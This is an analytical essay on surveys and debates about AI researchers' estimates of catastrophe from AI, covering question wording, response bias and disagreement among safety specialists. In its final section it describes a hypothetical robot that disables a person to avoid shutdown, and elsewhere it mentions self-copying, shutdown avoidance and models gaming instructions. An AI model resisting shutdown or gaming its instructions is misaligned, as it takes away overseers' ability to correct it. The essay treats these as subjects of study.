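Respondents also rated whether the text was plausible and convincing, and Russell's excerpt did best. Some readers of other texts scathingly rejected the arguments. One objected to forecasts that count on "OOM-level improvements" (tenfold gains) within a given number of years, and compared them to extrapolations of Moore's law. Another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

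The 2023 AI Impacts responses would probably allow a much larger test. A random half of those respondents read the passage from Russell's essay, about 60 times as many people as in Field's Russell group, and they gave probabilities of catastrophe, which Field didn't ask for.

### What Gates's interviewees said afterwards

Gates's interviews lasted up to an hour each and exposed people to much more argument than Field's texts did. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees, and 82 (95%) replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work.

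Partway through the project, Gates also began asking people during the interview whether they had changed their minds about anything. Of the 58 asked, 24 (41%) said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave ambiguous answers. The 41% overstates how common such changes were, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 interviewees changed their minds, the share would be 25%.

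People who said they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect months later, with a rank correlation of .49 among 50 people. Their answers seem to reflect something more stable than a passing mood. But an agreeable person might say yes both times, especially to someone who had spent an hour talking to them.

Gates had no control group, so nobody knows how many researchers would report a lasting effect after an hour's conversation about another topic, such as fairness in machine learning. It is also impossible to tell from the answers how much of the effect came from the interview and how much from whatever else the researchers read or heard in the following months. People often can't tell what changed their beliefs, and Gates had no numerical estimates from before the interview to compare with later ones.

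The question about lasting effects didn't ask about the direction or size of any change. A researcher could truthfully report a lasting effect if she came away thinking the case for AI risk was weaker than she had feared, if her estimate of catastrophe rose from 1% to 2%, or if she had only learned that some people work on alignment for a living. Gates found that neither acceptance of the arguments nor forecasts of AGI predicted who would report a lasting effect. If the effect had usually been persuasion, people who accepted the arguments should have reported it more often, although some of them may have agreed beforehand and had less reason to change their views.

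There is better evidence of which way people changed their minds on one belief, whether AGI will ever exist. Thirty interviewees said at some point that it never would, but nine of them also gave a period in which it might. Four of the nine said it would take more than 200 years, three said 50 to 200 years and two said less than 50. Shermohammed and Gates checked the order in four of these transcripts, and in each the person had said "never" first. So a few people apparently moved during the conversation towards expecting AGI, the belief that best predicted acceptance of the alignment argument. However, a move from "never" to "in more than 200 years" might not change a person's estimate of catastrophe this century.

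If the learning explanation is right, newcomers should change more than people who already know the subject. Gates saw a hint that the interview had more lasting effects on people new to AI safety, but couldn't tell whether the pattern was real.

### Which readings researchers found compelling

Gates also worked on a pilot study, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, which tested eight introductions to AI safety on about 28 randomly selected authors from three leading machine-learning conferences. Each participant went through all eight in a set order and rated, on seven-point scales, how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

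*More is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, came first on all three scales. Ajeya Cotra's *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* and Joe Carlsmith's talk *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* ranked lowest overall and received the least agreement. Russell's essay came fifth. Respondents generally preferred technical material by machine-learning researchers to more philosophical material. They complained about speculation and an emphasis on fears, and asked for empirical evidence.

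The low agreement with Carlsmith counts against Field's suggestion that many sceptics know only a cartoonish version of the concern. Carlsmith breaks the argument into premises and gives each a probability. The premises include that people will have strong incentives to build capable, goal-directed systems, and that it will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways. Researchers who heard or read this careful version agreed with it less than with most of the others. They may have had trouble with the style, since they disliked philosophical approaches, but they had been given an explanation of the idea.

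The pilot measured respondents' approval of the readings, not whether their views about risk changed. A commenter on the post pointed out that some of the better-liked pieces say less about existential risk, and that the two most direct ones were unpopular. Readers may therefore agree more readily with a gentle introduction because it requires them to accept less. One of the eight items, Gates's own talk about the interviews, came second overall, but some respondents may have been reluctant to criticise the work of someone running the study.

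All eight items date from 2022 or earlier. Later experiments in which reasoning models game their instructions are closer to the empirical evidence these researchers wanted, so repeating the pilot with current material might get a more favorable response.

### Four months of argument in a forecasting tournament

A few minutes or an hour may be too little time to change someone's estimate of the risk of human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects that gave people much longer. The first, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts on different threats to humanity, about 30 of them AI specialists, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money for persuading others.

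By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to the institute's summary of the AI forecasts. Extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% for experts and 2.13% for superforecasters.

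In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute reported that few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise concluded that neither side had materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They considered this puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, who adjust their beliefs exactly as much as the evidence warrants. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they can't be proven wrong for decades. In support of this, they found that the strongest proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

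The participants may have argued less than the length of the tournament suggests. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten most of the details by the time it came, and described teammates as mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted calls to discuss disagreements in depth and doubted that comment threads were adequate for this. A reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which would have left fewer people to make the case for concern.

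### Eight weeks between sceptics and the concerned

The institute designed its second project partly to answer such criticisms. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptical and 11 concerned participants in April and May 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project, recommended many of them.

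Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The sceptics received a reading list on existential risk from AI, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's views. Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

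| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

After a median of 80 hours' work, the sceptics' median estimate had risen by 0.02 percentage points. Their mean fell, moving slightly away from the other side. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who raised an estimate just to correct a typo.

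The concerned group's estimates moved more, but mostly for other reasons. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six credited the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk, which grew quickly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, and one gave no explanation. One participant, who went from 60% to 30% partly because of the change in public attitudes, accounts for well over half of the fall in the group's mean.

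Ignorance of the other side's arguments does not explain the remaining gap well. In a final survey, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics' summaries of the concerned group's case largely matched that group's own. The sceptics named the difficulty of alignment, the incentives that make developers careless, and instrumental convergence, which one of them summarised as "possible, perhaps likely, under certain preconditions". A person can therefore know the concept, see why others find it alarming and still think a catastrophe this century is extremely unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach, and some participants complained that the other group misunderstood them.

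Sceptics who had weighed the arguments fairly from the start would also have moved very little, so the small change in their estimates doesn't show that they refused to listen. A forecaster's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A sceptic at 0.1% should therefore give herself at most a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, because a greater chance would by itself bring the average above 0.1%. She should give herself at most a 0.5% chance of ending up at 20%, the concerned group's final median. This calculation doesn't show that 0.1% was a reasonable starting estimate.

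Recruitment also made large changes less likely. The institute chose the sceptics for their low estimates, from a tournament in which other people had already spent months trying to persuade them. Anyone whom those arguments had moved to 5% would not have qualified. The institute likewise chose concerned participants whom it expected to give estimates above 10%. The project is therefore a good test of whether long discussion brings committed opponents together, but a poor test of how 80 hours of study would affect a computer vision researcher who had never heard of instrumental convergence.

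The sceptics usually found theoretical arguments unpersuasive, but said they would become more worried if evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that a system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The concerned group would become less worried if years passed without such a finding. Another highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of important new evidence, although deference to the group could also explain it.

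## How question wording and participation affect the figures

The average estimate of catastrophe in a survey depends partly on the wording of the question and on which researchers choose to answer. AI Impacts tested the effect of wording in ESPAI by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of its extinction question. The effect of participation is harder to measure because nobody knows how the researchers who ignored the invitation would have answered.

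### Three versions of the extinction question

All three versions asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. One gave the cause as "future AI advances". Another gave it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The last repeated the wording about AI advances but added a limit of 100 years. Grace and colleagues reported these answers:

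| Cause given in the question | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The general version had 1,321 respondents in 2023, the version about control had 661, and the one with a time limit had 655. The 2022 groups were much smaller, with 149 and 162 respondents.

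The general version already includes failures of control, along with other catastrophes, such as a government deliberately killing everyone with an AI-designed weapon. Answers to the control version should therefore have been lower, but they were higher in both years.

The doubled median makes the effect look bigger than it is because answers cluster at 5% and 10%. In the control group, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with 47% in the general group. This difference of about four percentage points (95% confidence interval: about zero to nine) was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

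The means are less sensitive to this clustering, and they also differ. In 2023 the gap was 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 5.5. In 2022 it was 4.8 points in the same direction, though the groups were so small that this could have been chance. Naming loss of control therefore seems to raise estimates by about an eighth of a standard deviation.

One likely reason is that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily they can imagine it. A traveller might put her chance of missing tomorrow's flight at 2%, but her chance of missing it because of traffic at 4%, since being asked about traffic makes her picture the motorway. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. The phrase "inability to control" suggests roughly how extinction would come about, which respondents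 asked about "AI advances" have to work out for themselves.

If that is what happened, the effect is larger than 3.2 points, because consistent answers to the control version would have been lower than those to the general one. For example, if a quarter of the 16.2% was for misuse and other causes, the control version should have averaged about 12%, roughly seven points less than it did. But some respondents may have read the questions in a way that makes their answers consistent. They might blame such a disaster on human failure and so not count it as caused by AI advances.

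Respondents were more consistent about the time limit. The question with a 100-year limit had a slightly lower mean than the one without a limit, as it should.

There is a larger inconsistency between the extinction answers and the answers to ESPAI's question about the long-run effects of HLMI. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, while the three versions of the extinction question averaged about 16.6%. The 9% should if anything have been the higher figure, because it covered a broader category of disasters and respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist. The format may explain the gap. Someone with no idea might have put 20% on each of the five long-run outcomes, but 50% when asked for only one number.

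Whether researchers seem to have become less worried depends on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean estimate for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, but the means for the two extinction questions asked in both years hardly changed.

Wording could also change how strongly acceptance of the concepts is linked to estimates of catastrophe. If mentioning lost control raises estimates mainly among people who already find instrumental convergence plausible, the link will be stronger among respondents whose question mentioned it than among those asked the general question. Answers to the version mentioning lost control were slightly more spread out, with a standard deviation of 26 points compared with 23, as such an uneven effect would produce. This is only weak evidence, because the spread of answers like these usually grows with their average.

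### Examples of rare events

Karger and colleagues, who ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, found a much larger effect when they surveyed members of the public. When they asked 912 college graduates for percentages, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey, they first gave participants from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Participants then filled in the X in "1 in X", and the median for AI-caused extinction fell to 1 in 30 million.

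The estimate fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. This made extinction from AI three times less likely than a given baby becoming president. The lower estimate isn't obviously the more considered one. People who think in percentages tend to choose whole numbers, but a list of examples that includes lightning deaths and future presidents suggests that tiny numbers are appropriate. Karger and colleagues changed the examples and the format together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

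Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might affect AI researchers, but they expect quantitative training to make the effect smaller. They also note that respondents who had thought more about advanced AI gave higher estimates. These respondents have presumably had more practice at reasoning about unlikely events, so if practice led to tiny estimates, theirs should have been lower. This is a reasonable argument against an effect of six orders of magnitude but a weak one against a smaller effect, because people who are worried about AI may think about it more.

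AI Impacts also argues in its FAQ that a researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see why she would write 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and AI Impacts says it would be strange if those answers also stood for minuscule chances. It adds that nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, and that even if the result held up, researchers would still have to find out which format gives better forecasts.

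The argument about whole numbers is the least convincing, because the college graduates' answers largely contradict it. Their median was 2% in one format and far below a thousandth of a percent in the other. The argument from high answers is better. Even if every answer of 5% or less meant "almost impossible", 47% of the general group would still have given at least 10%. The statistician Joshua Blake's worry about rounding is more modest. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post announcing the results, he guessed that many people use 5% to mean "small chance, don't know", and treated the published median as an upper limit on what researchers believe.

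The effect on the link between concepts and estimates depends on whose answers would change. Dividing everyone's estimate by the same number would leave any rank correlation unchanged. But people with settled views might keep their estimates while everyone else dropped to one in a million. If those with settled views are mostly people who know and accept the alignment concepts, the link would look much stronger than it does when people answer in percentages. Repeating the experiment with AI researchers and also asking them about the concepts would test this.

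### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Some researchers object to the survey's whole approach. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the views of Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AI Impacts invited him to take part in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher expects. In his view, almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted careful analysis of each risk and doubted that most respondents were doing it.

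He is right that the question on the long-run effects of HLMI assumes HLMI will exist. If a respondent thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, then the respondent's overall estimate of that outcome from HLMI is only 5%. A newspaper that reported the 10% without the assumption would double that estimate. But none of the three versions of the extinction question includes this assumption, and their means were higher, so it can't have produced the high extinction figures.

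Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The control version is slightly more specific about this, and it received higher estimates. A detailed scenario might lower estimates if it made respondents consider each step and how it could fail.

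Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Critics had also pointed to funding from organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace answered that her colleagues' opinions vary and that she has written a defence of the case against AI causing extinction. AI Impacts adds in its FAQ that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction from AI. It agrees that experts' predictions are unreliable, but argues that they can still correct the belief that nobody in the field is worried.

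This last argument answers only part of Dietterich's objection. A researcher who intuitively answers 5% isn't dismissing the danger, but she may not have assessed it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented on Grace's post that typical machine-learning researchers haven't thought very seriously about AI's effects. He considered this a much bigger problem for interpreting the results than who took part.

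### Who answered and who didn't

Dietterich's refusal also illustrates how opinions can influence participation. With a 15% response rate, this could have a large effect on the figures. About 1,020 respondents, 38% of those who answered, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Among all 18,459 people AI Impacts reached, the share who would give such an answer could be anywhere from about 6%, if nobody else would, to about 91%, if everybody else would. Only evidence or assumptions about the people who didn't reply can narrow this range.

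AI Impacts tried to keep people's views from affecting whether they took part. Its invitation was vague, although it linked to past surveys and named some of the organisers' institutions. In a pilot, it offered $50 to 5% of the researchers and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone the money. Payment helps because it gives people with no interest in the topic a reason to take part. More money might not help, since Grace said that an offer of $100 the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

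Grace and colleagues report that 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it. Even if the missing 5% were all less worried than everyone else, the true median would be the answer now at the 47.5th percentile, which AI Impacts calculates is still 5%.

Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, as Dietterich seems to have done. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction. If all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, including them would lower the share giving it at least a 10% chance from 38% to 32%, and the median to just below 5%. This assumption is extreme because people also close surveys when they are busy.

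Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had responded to the survey and 589 who hadn't. Compared with invitees in general, people in industry were 61% as likely to respond, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, told Scientific American she suspected that junior researchers with fewer emails to answer are more likely to take part. The lower response rate among highly cited people fits that suspicion.

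These imbalances probably didn't change the risk figures much. Respondents in academia and industry gave the same median estimate of extinction risk. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a median of 10%, so underrepresenting them would make the overall estimate too low.

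The comparison can't show whether worry about AI affected the decision to respond among people with the same job, sex and citation count. AI Impacts thinks that safety researchers were probably more likely to respond, but that there were too few of them to affect the results much, and that the median would still be 5% if everyone who had thought even moderately about the subject were excluded.

Below Grace's post, a commenter called lilly argued that this was not enough. Some leading medical journals want response rates above 60%, she or he noted, and researchers who find the danger implausible might well have ignored the survey. Christiano replied with an estimate of how much this could matter. If worried researchers are k times as likely to respond as others, and make up a share s of the respondents, their true share is s / (s + k(1 − s)). For an observed share of 40%, the results are:

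| Who is more likely to respond | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Worried researchers, by a factor of 3 | 18% |
| Worried researchers, by a factor of 2 | 25% |
| Worried researchers, by a factor of 1.5 | 31% |
| Unworried researchers, by a factor of 1.5 | 50% |

Christiano thought it implausible that concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI and response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of about 1.5 at most. He therefore expected the true share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to be between roughly 30% and 50%. Applying the 1.5 to concern about AI is a guess, since opinions about AI could affect participation more than a person's employer does. But even with a factor of three, nearly one researcher in five would give at least a 10% chance, so selective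 response is unlikely to account for nearly all of the concern.

### How selective response can create or hide a link

Selective response can distort correlations, and this effect is harder to predict than its effect on averages. Suppose half of 1,000 researchers accept instrumental convergence, and 40% of each half give a high catastrophe estimate, so acceptance and high estimates are uncorrelated. The table shows what a survey would find under four response patterns, each with an overall response rate of 14% or 15%.

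| Response rates | High estimates among those who accept the concept | High estimates among the rest | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% for everyone | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 30% for people who accept the concept and are worried, 10% for everyone else | 67% | 40% | .26 |
| 6% for people who neither accept it nor are worried, 18% for everyone else | 40% | 67% | −.26 |
| 7% for people who do neither, 14% for those who do one, 28% for those who do both | 57% | 57% | 0 |

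If people who both accept the alignment concepts and worry about catastrophe are especially keen to take part, perhaps because they see the survey as a chance to warn others, the survey shows a positive link even when none exists. If either belief alone is enough to interest someone, the survey shows a negative link instead, which could cancel out a real positive one. In the last row, acceptance and worry each double the chance of responding, so the survey greatly exaggerates how common high estimates are but correctly shows no link.

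A survey can therefore get the average wrong and the correlation right, or the reverse. Neither the response rate alone nor a comparison of jobs and citation counts shows which has happened. ESPAI's vague invitation should weaken all of these patterns, because people can't easily let their views on extinction affect whether they respond before they learn that the survey asks about it. The patterns are a greater risk for Field, who invited safety researchers along with others and heard back from about 10% of the people he emailed. The convinced and worried respondents in the table's second row produce a link about as strong as the one he found.

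AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 to take the survey and measuring how their answers differ. If the extra money persuaded reluctant researchers to take part, the same experiment could test the correlation between acceptance of alignment concepts and estimates of catastrophe. If the correlation only reflects who chose to respond, it should shrink as more of these researchers join, but if it is real, it should remain.

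### Surveys that start from other questions

Surveys that don't begin with extinction give a different impression of what researchers worry about. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise ESPAI for treating researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge. They think asking for probabilities hides the diversity and uncertainty of researchers' opinions. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 AI preprint authors to take an unpaid survey, and they analysed 4,260 responses. One question was open: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

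Of the 3,718 people who wrote a response, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues present the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention it receives.

The result is compatible with ESPAI's, since a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because they had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together the five categories come to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers were in more than one. Participation may have been a bigger problem than in ESPAI, since the responses analysed amount to about 4%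 of the people invited.

O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 475 AAAI members. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. These answers are only weak evidence about catastrophe estimates, but they concern one of the premises behind those estimates. They date from March 2026 at the latest, and rapid progress since then may have changed respondents' views.

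Another survey, by Bao and colleagues, covered 2,352 AI scientists. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people by similar patterns of answers without defining the groups in advance. The largest group, 40.9%, was ambivalent and saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 28.8% had ambiguous views, 20.6% were positive, 9.5% were sceptical and 0.2% were indifferent. Among the public, only 21.2% were ambivalent. Similarly, 64% of ESPAI respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A single scale from optimism to pessimism would put many of these people in the middle, beside colleagues who expect AI to change little. Bao and colleagues compared the groups by political ideology, deference to scientific authority and news consumption, so it remains open whether the groups differ in their knowledge of alignment concepts.

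Some older surveys came closer to asking about catastrophe. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 524 researchers answered almost the same question about long-run outcomes as ESPAI's. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in all three ESPAI waves, so the estimate is less stable than the matching ESPAI results suggest. In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. "Plausibly" has no agreed numerical meaning, but those who agreed were unwilling to rule such a catastrophe out.

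None of these surveys measured acceptance of the alignment concepts. The closest comparison comes from O'Donovan and colleagues, who asked whether AGI is inevitable. Of their respondents, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who believed AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Similarly, Gates's interviewees who expected AGI were more willing to accept the alignment argument. A leading question can't have produced the pattern in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, because nobody explained the argument to respondents and the question didn't mention extinction. The correlation is only about .1, partly because so few people in either group named these worries. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so the belief doesn't lead to caution in any simple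 way.

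## Researchers who know the concepts and still disagree

Safety specialists disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. In one survey of people who work on long-term AI risk, answers ran from 2% to 98%. These specialists would largely agree if people gave low estimates mainly because they had never learned the alignment concepts. Some well-known sceptics also understand instrumental convergence and can say where they think the argument for danger goes wrong.

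### Surveys of safety specialists

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveyed about 117 people who research long-term AI risk, and 44 replied (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, 2021). He asked two questions about how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The median answer was 20% when the stated cause was too little technical safety research, and 30% when it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

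The respondent with the lowest estimates answered about 2% to both questions but put the chance that humans achieve AGI at 94%, so doubt about achieving AGI can't explain the low answers. The respondent with the highest estimates answered 98% and 96%. Part of the spread came from the wording, since a future can be wonderful and still fall far short of what was possible. One person who answered 50% to the question about unintended behaviour said a narrower reading would lower their answer to about 15%.

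Answers to that question also varied by employer. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI averaged 80%, those at OpenAI 21%, and everyone who named an employer other than MIRI 28%. The groups were small, but everyone in them worked on the subject, so the gap of almost 60 points between MIRI and OpenAI is unlikely to be explained by whether respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. Organisations may hire people who already share their outlook, or colleagues may persuade one another. Leaving out the five MIRI respondents would lower the overall mean only from 40% to about 35%.

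Even an insider, Bensinger, overestimated how far the field agreed. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the survey's question about too little research. Of the 19 survey respondents in that group, 11 (58%) did.

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett had surveyed a similar population in August 2020 and published the results in 2021. They invited 135 safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. The median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% and the mean was 23%. Both are lower than Bensinger's figures for unintended behaviour, and the median is a third of his, although the question covered more causes, including war and misuse. The difference may partly reflect the sample, since only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared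 with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. The answer format may also have mattered, because respondents chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%.

In the survey's main question, respondents supposed that an AI catastrophe had happened and estimated how likely each of several causes was. Three of the causes involved misaligned AI: one system that quickly takes over the world, many systems that learn to seek influence, and systems that pursue easily measured goals in place of what people care about. The others were war, misuse and anything else. Each of the five named causes had a median estimate between 10% and 12.5%, but each also received at least one estimate of 70% or more. Two specialists who give the same probability of catastrophe may therefore have quite different views of what would cause it.

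After years of study, 69% thought it less likely than they had in their first year in the field that a single system would take over, the best-known scenario and the one closest to Bostrom's. Some of them may have lowered their estimate only because they came to think other scenarios more likely.

The most recent of these surveys took place in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields. The organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, and at least one respondent had nuclear war in mind. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely,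 and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

| Sample | Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and governance researchers, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 75 replies | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger's respondents, 2021 | Future much less valuable because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 44 replies | 30% | 40% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 59 | 25% | 34% |
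| ESPAI respondents, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |

All three specialist samples gave higher average estimates than ESPAI respondents did. But the summit attendees disagreed about as much as ESPAI respondents, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points compared with 23. If a survey combined equal numbers from these two groups, group membership would account for only about an eighth of the variation in estimates. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, and the attendees were closer together in one respect because none of them answered below 5%, whereas many ESPAI respondents did.

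Nobody tested these specialists on the concepts, but people who lead safety organisations almost certainly know what the alignment problem is. Their forecasts of when AGI will arrive also explain little of the disagreement. Attendees who expected it sooner tended to give higher estimates of catastrophe, but the correlation was −.25, or about 6% of shared variation.

The high averages are weak evidence that knowledge raises estimates, because the people sampled had chosen to work on the danger. The organisers of the 2026 survey warned about this, and a critic added that the summit mostly drew on one circle of like-minded people. People without specialist knowledge can also give high estimates. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a median well above the summit's.

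### LeCun, Russell and the coffee robot

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article arguing that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Several leading researchers then debated it in the comments on LeCun's Facebook post, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces their comments.

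Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the person would interfere with probability p, leaving the person alone is worth 1 − p and pressing the button is worth 1. The robot's best plan is therefore to press the button whenever p is above 0, even if nobody has given it hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

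LeCun had heard this argument before and wrote, "It's not that I don't understand it." He thought it would matter only if people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine were foolish enough to give it a goal with no safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. In Russell's example, a safeguard could be a penalty h for harming someone. Pressing the button would then be worth 1 − h, and the robot would leave the person alone whenever h was larger than p.

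Russell and LeCun therefore disagreed about whether designers will include the right penalties, and what happens if they leave one out. Russell answered that companies put wrong objectives into powerful systems all the time. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, had mentioned that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, since Facebook had given a bad objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw it as an ordinary mistake that people noticed and corrected, much as engineers made aircraft safer after early jetliners lost their wings.

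LeCun eventually said the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building systems that are powerful enough to threaten humanity and have bad objectives nobody can change. Instrumental convergence bears directly on that risk, because if a capable system tends to protect its goals, it will resist the corrections LeCun was relying on. Correcting the objectives works for a system like Facebook's, which could not oppose an update, but a sceptic still has to explain why it would work for a system that could.

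He also argued that even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable, and that people could build a second machine specialised in stopping it. Zador added that killing people would be a risky strategy for a robot, because humans would retaliate. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, inferred that Russell feared the defensive machines could be misaligned too, and would be armed.

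How much safety these layers add depends on whether they would fail together. If there are four layers and each fails independently one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000. But if there is a 5% chance that the system is capable enough to defeat every layer at once, the risk is at least 5%. Two researchers who agree about Russell's robot could therefore give risk estimates that differ by a factor of 500 because they disagree on this point.

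Bengio also suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept even a 0.1% existential risk. If so, they disagreed partly about how much risk is tolerable, which a survey of probability estimates alone would not measure. Bengio himself worried that as companies and AI systems grow more powerful, mistakes do more damage and leave less time to react. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, agreed that aligning AI with human values was still a research challenge but was more optimistic than Russell about meeting it.

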